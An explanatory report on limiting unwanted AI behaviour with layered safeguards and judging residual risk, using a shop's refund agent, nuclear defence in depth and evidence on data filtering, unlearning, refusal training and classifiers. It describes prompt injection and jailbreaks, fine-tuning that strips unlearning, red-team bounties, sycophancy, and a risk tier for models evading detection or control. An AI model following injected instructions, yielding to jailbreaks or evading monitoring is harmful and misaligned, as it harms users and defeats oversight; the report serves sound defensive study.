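# Limiting unwanted behaviour of AI systems with layered safeguards, and judging the risk that remains

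## What containing unwanted behaviour means, and what residual risk is

An AI system sometimes does things that its developer, or the company running it, did not want it to do. It may state a falsehood, help a fraudster or follow an instruction from someone not authorised to give it. No known training method rules this out. Developers therefore add safeguards, which make unwanted behaviour rarer or less damaging, and then judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is small enough to accept. Much of this vocabulary comes from older industries, above all nuclear power, whose engineers also run machinery they cannot make perfectly safe.

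An online shop might let customers write to an AI agent, an AI system that can use tools and take actions as well as produce text. The agent reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Much of what goes wrong with larger systems can also go wrong with this one, and the sums of money involved are easy to picture.

### How a language model comes to behave as it does

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the training of such models into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and runs the model on it for weeks or months. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions or trillions of numbers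 that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of dealing with a customer.

Post-training adapts the base model to its intended use. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind of reply they preferred more likely. Developers typically alternate this training with tests until the results meet their specification.

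With an ordinary program, a programmer at the shop could write a rule that blocks any refund more than thirty days after purchase. Anyone on the staff can read the rule, the computer applies it to every request, and if a refund goes out on day 31, somebody can find the faulty line. A language model contains no such line. The developer can reward replies that respect the limit during training, or the shop can state the limit in the model's instructions, but either step makes the right reply more likely without guaranteeing it. Training also aims at a stand-in for what the developer wants. The International AI Safety Report points out that predicting the next word well is only partly the same as being accurate and helpful. When the model does go wrong, researchers often cannot trace how that input led to that output.

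The agent also includes ordinary software around the model, though, such as the order database, the refund tool, and perhaps a filter that checks incoming and outgoing messages. That software can still enforce hard rules. If the refund tool rejects requests after thirty days, the model can't issue a refund on day 31, whatever it writes. Much of the practical work of containment depends on this difference between the model, whose behaviour its developer can only make more or less likely, and the system, parts of which follow rules that someone wrote.

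### Four kinds of unwanted behaviour

The simplest kind of unwanted behaviour is error. For example, the agent tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for sixty days when the limit is thirty. Nobody provoked the mistake, and only the customer might gain from it. When a model presents inaccurate information as fact, people in the field call it a hallucination.

Misuse starts with the user. For example, a customer falsely claims that a parcel never came, and the agent pays. Some users go further and write a jailbreak, which is an input designed to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

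A third party can also manipulate the system while its user does nothing wrong. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that line as if its user had written it, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The shop's agent is exposed to the same attack whenever it opens an attachment. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any input designed to get around a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks, so a published success rate for "prompt injection" may cover both.

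Finally, unwanted behaviour can come from tendencies that a model acquires in training and shows across many conversations. A common example is sycophancy, where the model flatters or agrees with its user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic agent might grant refunds to whoever complains hardest. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Misalignment is the broader term for a model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

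Real incidents can involve more than one of these kinds. A customer who flatters the agent into an undeserved refund is misusing it by exploiting one of its tendencies. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because a measure that works on one may do nothing for another. For example, giving the agent an up-to-date returns policy will reduce its errors but won't stop fraudsters.

The International AI Safety Report groups risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are effects of AI on society at large, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking. They can arise even when systems behave exactly as intended, and the experts who wrote the report expect layered safeguards to be less effective against them.

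### Risk before and after safeguards

The same experts define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If the agent wrongly refunds $40 in one of every thousand conversations, the average loss is four cents a conversation. If it wrongly refunds $4,000 in one of every hundred thousand, the average is the same. But a shop with little cash in reserve may be able to absorb frequent small losses and still be badly hurt by a single large one. The average hides this difference, so it helps to consider probability and severity separately.

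Inherent risk is the risk without any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with all the safeguards in place. For example, someone riding in a car without a seat belt has some chance of being injured in a crash. Wearing a belt makes injury less likely and usually less severe, but people wearing belts still get hurt, and that remaining chance of harm is the residual risk. The belt doesn't make a crash less likely, so reducing that risk takes other measures, such as good brakes or a slower road.

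For the shop, inherent risk is the risk from an agent with no safeguards, which might refund any order in full to anyone who asks. Training the model to turn down doubtful claims lowers the probability of a wrong refund, and a $50 cap on what the agent can refund on its own lowers the severity. The residual risk is mostly small wrong refunds that the model approves and that fall under the cap, plus whatever the shop failed to think of. Nobody can directly measure the risks the shop missed, which is a reason to treat any figure for residual risk as an estimate.

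Large developers make a similar comparison for much more serious harms, such as help with building weapons. Many have published Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will handle serious risks from their most capable models. These frameworks commonly require the developer to test what the model can do before applying safeguards, and to analyse the residual risk or make a safety case after applying them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

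### Where the idea of layers comes from

The usual way to reduce residual risk is to layer safeguards so that a failure in one does not by itself cause harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet another behind it. During the Second World War, the people responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense", which included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators.

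A 1957 US government study of major reactor accidents, which the NRC (2016) quotes, stated explicitly that even a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". Wellock finds the term "defense in depth" first used in 1958, again at Hanford, and applied to civilian reactors in 1965. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that people had not always used or defined the term consistently.

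The fullest version among these comes from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems catch deviations.
3. Engineered safety features deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw.
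4. Accident management limits the severe ones.
5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from radiation that has escaped.

A shop could build a rough equivalent from a well-trained model, a filter that flags odd requests, the refund cap, a staff member who can freeze payments, and a procedure for getting money back.

The group put prevention first, reasoning that a plant generally performs worse once it leaves normal conditions, which makes later measures less predictable. It also set conditions that people who borrow the idea tend to forget. The levels should be independent of one another, and fires, floods and earthquakes deserve special attention because they could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. A plant should not run with one level missing just because it has others. The group did not guarantee safety even with all of this in place.

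The Swiss cheese model, which most people now associate with layered safety, came from the psychologist James Reason. He began studying human error in the early 1970s after he spooned cat food into his teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how the model developed. In 1987, Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched it on a paper napkin in a pub while trying to work out how accidents happen in organisations. "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes," Reason recalled. Rob Lee suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason published the best-known version of the model in a medical journal.

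In *Human error*, Reason (2000) likened each defence to a slice of cheese. Every slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. For an accident to happen, holes in many slices must briefly line up so that a hazard can pass through them all. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model, but report that critics have called it simplistic and too general.

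Layers may fail together, even though the model draws them as separate slices, and this weakness matters a good deal for AI. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health-research agency, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals guard against it by marking the side on X-rays, having the surgeon sign the site on meeting the patient, and checking again in the operating room. In an emergency, haste can make all three fail. A cause that makes several layers fail on the same case is a shared failure, and how much protection the layers give together depends heavily on how common such causes are.

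AI policy researchers deliberately adopted the idea. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) opened their case with a US bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation sequence, and a simple switch, the only one of its four safety mechanisms still working, prevented the explosion. They recommended layers for AI as well, but advised against copying the nuclear scheme directly. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs and can be shut down into a safe state, while AI systems change quickly and fail in many more ways. Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity as a model because AI systems also face attackers. In Reason's model, the holes line up by chance, but a fraudster whose refund claim fails can reword it and try again.

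Two years later Bengio and colleagues reported that developers were adopting the strategy, and they illustrated it with a Swiss cheese diagram. The slices are safeguards applied in training, safeguards around the deployed product, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb the harm that gets through. The International AI Safety Report has a similar diagram and defines defence in depth as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards. The nuclear engineers treated independence as something a designer has to work for. Defining the layers as independent does not make them so, and a filter built on the same model as the agent it checks may well be fooled by the same trick.

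### Limiting behaviour and removing its cause

Reason also used a comparison with mosquitoes, which keep coming if people only swat them one at a time. He thought it better to put up good defences and drain the swamp where they breed. The swamp stood for what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, which can exist in an organisation for years before they contribute to an accident.

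A developer faces a similar choice over a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues contrast removing harmful material from the pre-training data, so that the model never acquires the capability, with training the model to refuse requests it could fulfil. Removing the data addresses the cause, but early evidence suggests that it works better against complex behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. Developers will also find it hard to be sure they have caught every harmful document in such large datasets. Removal can also make the model less useful, since programmers and attackers both benefit from skill at writing code.

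The shop could also remove a cause by taking away the refund tool and having the agent draft refunds for a clerk to approve. Hardly any wrong payments would then go out on the agent's decision alone, but the shop would lose most of its reason for having the agent, and the agent would still misquote the returns policy. Containment deals with the causes that remain, either because nobody yet knows how to remove them or because removing them would mean giving up too much.

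### The order of the work

The shop starts by listing the harms it fears and who or what could cause each one. It then sets the most risk it will accept. It should do this before choosing safeguards, because a firm that has already paid for a filter will be tempted to call whatever gets past it tolerable. Next, the shop chooses safeguards to suit the harms and combines them, looking for causes that could make several fail at once. It tests them by trying to make the agent fail. It uses the failure rates to estimate how much harm to expect in a month of real use, and compares that estimate with the level it set. Someone then decides whether to release the agent, restrict it further or drop it. If the agent is released, the shop keeps monitoring it, because customers find new uses for it and fraudsters find new approaches. After a bad month, the shop may need to revisit its original list of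 harms.

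## Naming the harms and setting a tolerable level before choosing safeguards

Before the shop picks any safeguards, it needs a written threat model, which is an account of how the refund agent could cause harm. It states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what resources. "Customers might abuse the agent" is too vague to be a threat model because it doesn't show where anyone could intervene.

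A more useful entry would set out the harm step by step. For example, a customer with a real account, a real order and no technical skill falsely claims that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order, accepts the story and calls the refund tool, which pays the customer's card. The shop loses the price of the order. Listing the steps shows where a safeguard could interrupt. Courier records might contradict the claim, or the tool might reject the amount. Another entry would describe an outsider who hides instructions in a document that an innocent customer then attaches. Unintended mistakes by the agent need entries too.

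*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several methods that older industries use to find harms nobody thinks of at first. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system's normal operation. For a refund, "no" could mean that the agent refuses an honest customer, and "more" could mean that the refund exceeds the order or is issued twice. In a failure mode and effects analysis, the team asks how each component (here the model, the order database and the refund tool) could fail and what would follow. The team then records the results and its assumptions in a risk register so that someone can check them later.

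Ziosi and colleagues warn that general-purpose AI strains these methods, which engineers developed for systems with clear boundaries. A refund agent comes fairly close to being such a system, but the company that trained the underlying model can't list everything its users will try. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

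### Estimating the inherent risk

With the routes to harm written down, the shop can put rough numbers on them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for each route and then add the routes together:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The shop's agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. Based on past records, the manager expects 2,000 of them, or one in 500, to include an attempt to get a wrongful refund, with an average refund of $100. An agent with no safeguards pays everyone who asks, so the probability of success is 1. The inherent loss is therefore 2,000 × 1 × $100 = $200,000 a year, or 20 cents a conversation.

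Past records are an unreliable basis for this because they contain only the frauds that somebody noticed. Anterola and colleagues had the same problem with cybercrime. They estimated worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI for 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The two figures differ in scope, but reported losses alone would clearly have been far too low an estimate. The $200,000 also assumes that the number of attempts won't rise, though it would if people learned that the agent paid everyone.

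Estimates for more serious harms are much rougher. Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm that a publicly available model would add if it could carry out a complete network intrusion. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies roughly $67 billion a year without the cut. They chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate.

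### Why the level comes before the results

The shop now writes down its tolerable level, which is an expected loss of no more than $10,000 a year and no single loss above $500. To meet the yearly limit, the safeguards must remove 95% of the inherent loss. At $100 per successful attempt, that means no more than 100 of the 2,000 attempts can succeed. The shop also limits single losses because a wrongful refund of $8,000 would be within the yearly limit but might still hurt the shop badly.

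The shop now has an estimate of its inherent risk but doesn't know how well any safeguard will perform, so this is the right time to set a tolerable level. Suppose it had bought a filter first and then found that losses of $30,000 a year remained. The manager could truthfully say that this was an 85% reduction and came to only three cents a conversation, and nobody would have an agreed limit to compare it with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a limit in advance guards against this.

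Koessler and colleagues also concede that the pressure then moves to the estimate. A manager who can't change the $10,000 can still lower the expected number of attempts. They suggest using outside assessors, or having different people judge different parts of the estimate so that no one person can steer the total.

A stated level also helps outsiders. Without one, Stelling and colleagues point out, observers have to infer what a company tolerates from the safeguards it uses, and can't easily see when it starts to tolerate more. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. The shop can still change its level, and may have good reason to raise it after a year of real use, but it should record the old figure, the new one and the reason.

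### A numerical limit

The shop's $10,000 is a numerical limit, the most direct kind of criterion. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges industrial risk, contains better-known examples. HSE limits workers' risk of death to 1 in 1,000 per year, with exceptions only for fairly unusual groups. For members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of wider society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable.

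Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

The main attraction of such limits is fairness. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant gets the same protection however profitable the plant is. Koessler and colleagues note that a common unit also lets a company compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it does the most good.

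In practice, numerical limits only partly determine which risks are tolerated. HSE calls its limits guidelines and admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of what the limit for workers allows. Public concern can also prompt action that the limits don't require. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities, although the historic death rate was low. Regulators also disagree widely about what level of risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

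For AI, the bigger obstacle is estimating the risk. A limit of 1 in 5,000 helps little if no one can tell whether the true figure is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000. Koessler and colleagues accepted that AI risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why systems fail. They recommended that companies define limits in terms of probability and severity, use those limits to work out which model capabilities would make the risk too high, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

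Companies have since adopted the capability tests, but most have not set the risk limits that were supposed to justify them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Yet Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, but lets them choose whether to include risk estimates too.

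OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes in its definition of severe harm a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses. California and New York use similar figures in their laws on advanced AI. HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but HSE sets a maximum frequency for them. OpenAI sets none, so its definition identifies which harms are severe but not how likely one may be before the risk is too high.

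### As low as reasonably practicable

A company that has met its limit may still have cheap improvements left to make. Under the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it must keep adding measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Because the disproportion must be gross, a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves may still be necessary.

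Suppose the shop has cut its expected loss to $9,000 a year, and one more check would cost $1,000 and prevent $4,000 of loss. Although the shop already meets its numerical limit, ALARP requires the check, but wouldn't require a $100,000 fraud team to prevent the last few hundred dollars of loss.

HSE combines the two ideas. It rules out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, it tolerates the risk only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. Below the broadly acceptable level, it doesn't usually press for further reductions, although operators must still take any reasonably practicable measure. Without the upper limit, a very dangerous activity could pass a comparison of costs and benefits simply because making it safer would be extremely expensive.

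Critics have called ALARP vague, and Koessler and colleagues also report complaints that it makes people too cautious and holds back innovation. AI adds two difficulties. First, HSE normally starts from recognised good practice and expects operators to follow it regardless of the estimated risk, but it acknowledges that new or little-studied hazards may have no such practice. Second, weighing costs against benefits requires comparable units. The shop can do this easily because it measures both in dollars, but Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly with high uncertainty and with harms that are hard to quantify, and the most serious AI risks have both.

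### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, a developer must add extra safeguards once a model is able to do a specified thing. Developers use capabilities as a proxy for risk because they are easier to test. A developer can find out whether a model is able to break into a test network without knowing how many criminals would use it that way. As a rough equivalent, the shop could require a clerk to approve each refund to a card other than the one that paid for the order, once the agent is able to send such refunds.

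OpenAI tracks four categories of serious risk: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It has defined three tiers for every category except manipulation. It considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also provisional.

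| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex work; can reliably evade several methods of detection |
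| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological one without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

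OpenAI adds a safety margin when it applies these tiers. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools or prompting may reveal greater ones. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

Capability thresholds can be concrete enough for outsiders to check. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold that a model crosses if it can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, completed it in two and six of ten attempts respectively.

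A model's capabilities are only part of the risk. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. That focus can make a threshold too strict where something else would prevent the harm, but it can also make one too lax. For example, a mediocre model with an unlimited refund tool could cost the shop far more than a highly capable one that can only draft replies.

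The thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber threshold in an earlier OpenAI framework, worded almost exactly like Tier 2 above, with Google DeepMind's, which depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of its policy. According to the International AI Safety Report, frameworks also differ in how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold.

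A developer whose model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities needs more safeguards, but still has to decide when they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore separates capability thresholds from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which apply once the safeguards are in place. It describes developers as basing these deployment thresholds on either a fixed historical standard or the additional risk that their own model brings.

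### Marginal risk

That additional risk is called marginal risk, and it is always relative to a baseline. Absolute risk is the total. If the shop's clerks paid out $7,000 a year on false claims, and the agent that takes over from them pays out $10,000, the agent's absolute risk is $10,000 a year and its marginal risk is $3,000.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, and it shows what a release would change. Koessler and colleagues also prefer it for existing harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase should be expressed as an amount, not a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

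Much then depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model as possible baselines. In its second CBRN tier, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as new models come out. A baseline that moves is riskier. Suppose the shop replaces its agent every year and accepts any new version that adds no more than $2,000 to the previous version's yearly losses. After five replacements, the shop's yearly loss could have risen from $10,000 to $20,000 even though every version passed the test. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn of this kind of drift and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

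Comparison with competitors is the most contentious version. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found explicit or implicit references to it in the frameworks of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, anyone who wants to cause harm can use that one, so strict safeguards on a second model achieve little. This argument has some merit, but it requires a company to judge a rival's model and safeguards from the outside. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. People can also combine two models to do damage they could not do with either alone.

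*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. The post also suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is only a 10% chance that whichever gets there first has made it safe. The total risk is about 89%, yet removing one developer lowers it by less than three percentage points. The commenter was correcting the post's arithmetic, but the example is also a good reason not to use marginal risk alone, because each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk despite the high total. A fixed baseline helps with gradual drift, but only a limit on absolute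 risk would catch this case.

### What the level covers, and who sets it

The shop's $10,000 limit applies only to wrongful refunds. If it allowed another $10,000 for each of nine other harms, it would accept $100,000 in all, perhaps without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators dealt with this problem for rocket launches. The regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same.

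Choosing the number is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually look at risks people already accept, such as driving, or copy limits from other industries, and seldom carry out a full cost-benefit analysis. The shop's choice is fairly easy because most of the money it could lose is its own, so it can start from what it can afford. A developer whose model might help someone build a weapon is putting at risk other people who have no say in the figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have a better claim than companies to set it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires companies to fix their criteria in advance so that they can't adjust them just before a release, but still lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

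## Safeguards inside the model and filters around it

To keep wrongful refunds under $10,000 a year, the shop must stop at least 1,900 of the 2,000 attempts it expects. It can try to change the model so that the agent itself turns down doubtful claims, and it can add separate checks on the agent's input and output. Much of the best evidence on both approaches comes from work on much more serious misuse, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons. The shop can use the same methods, but the figures reported in that work may not apply to refund claims.

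### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material before pre-training matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can then retrain the model or run it without filters, and the developer can't recall the copies.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Having a capable model read hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computing power, so they designed a filter with two steps. A simple program first looked for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, a model trained to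 sort text into categories, then read the rest to separate dangerous material from papers that merely mentioned a pathogen. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The classifier kept many harmless scientific documents in the training data. In the final phase of training, where O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents and the blocklist with the classifier removed 5.0%. For most of the training text, they used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of documents.

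The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The questions needed cleaning up first, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. On a harder version, which made the models rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

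The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) from the forbidden subject, across 10,000 training steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as earlier methods had, though those methods had withstood little. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the set they used, together with its accompanying tests, had cost its makers over $200,000.

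Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones, so a model with a search tool can look up the missing information itself. A company that runs the model on its own servers could make use of this by giving only vetted users access to a library of the withheld material.

The poorer results with offensive text may come from the difference between knowledge and tendencies. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost anywhere. The shop's case offers nothing useful to delete, because falsely claiming that a parcel never came takes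 no special knowledge.

### Unlearning and why retraining reverses it

If a model has already learned the dangerous material, its developer can try unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with an unlearning method called circuit breaking. In circuit breaking, the developer feeds the model examples of the unwanted material and adjusts its weights until the examples produce internal activity unrelated to what they produced before, while keeping the activity on ordinary text steady. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on straightforward tests, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

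Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, can reverse unlearning. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done this with fewer than 100 examples. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Further training then only has to remove the wrapper, which takes far less training than teaching the subject from scratch.

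In one experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon disabled the circuit-breaking protection, though nothing in the text was aimed at it. But models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. A company that fine-tunes a model protected by circuit-breaking on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps the weights private and users can't retrain the model. Models with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, also failed to use dangerous passages supplied to them, even when the passages contained the answer, which filtering alone did not prevent. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted several attacks better than models with either one, but none of them withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

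### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests and rewards the model for declining them. In adversarial training, the developer also writes attacks on the model and trains it to decline those. These refusals need no extra computing when the model is in use, because no separate model has to check the request. But the developer can train only on attacks that somebody has thought of, and the model still contains the harmful knowledge, which a new attack could extract.

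Attackers can get past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show that the success rate of attacks fell slowly, but that an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

How much refusal training helps depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training as its only safeguard, on two sets of attacks. The first was a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, from which the team had removed any that failed against a model with no refusal training. Claude's miss rate on these was 86%. The second was a sample of prompts written by human attackers. Claude's miss rate on these was only about 14%, but refusal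 training made hardly any difference, since the model without it missed only about 16%. That rate was low partly because the attackers had reworded their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

Refusal training helps with some of the shop's problems. For example, the agent can learn to turn down a customer who asks it to ignore the refund limit. But training can't teach it to spot a false claim about a missing parcel from the message alone, because an honest customer would write the same words, so the agent needs the courier's records to check the claim.

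### Classifiers trained from written rules

A filter around the model is a separate program that reads the conversation and can stop it. Early filters searched for forbidden words, but stronger ones are language models fine-tuned to score how harmful a text is. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it.

Such a classifier needs many thousands of labelled examples, and real requests for help with weapons are rare. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated the examples from a written list of rules, which they called a constitution. The rules cover what the classifier should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals. They also cover what it should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, because without a list of permitted topics the classifier blocks too much.

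A language model with no refusal training writes requests covering every category in the developer's rules, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a further model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developer adds ordinary harmless questions collected from contractors and trains two classifiers on all of these examples. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier rescores the reply after every token, so it can cut off an answer mid-sentence. The developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

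For the shop, the list might allow questions about how long a refund takes and forbid attempts to change the agent's instructions. An outsider who hides such an attempt in an attachment would then have to get it past a classifier trained on hundreds of variations.

Sharma and colleagues built two systems this way, and their results are easy to confuse. The prototype put robustness first. The team invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions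 across all their submissions combined.

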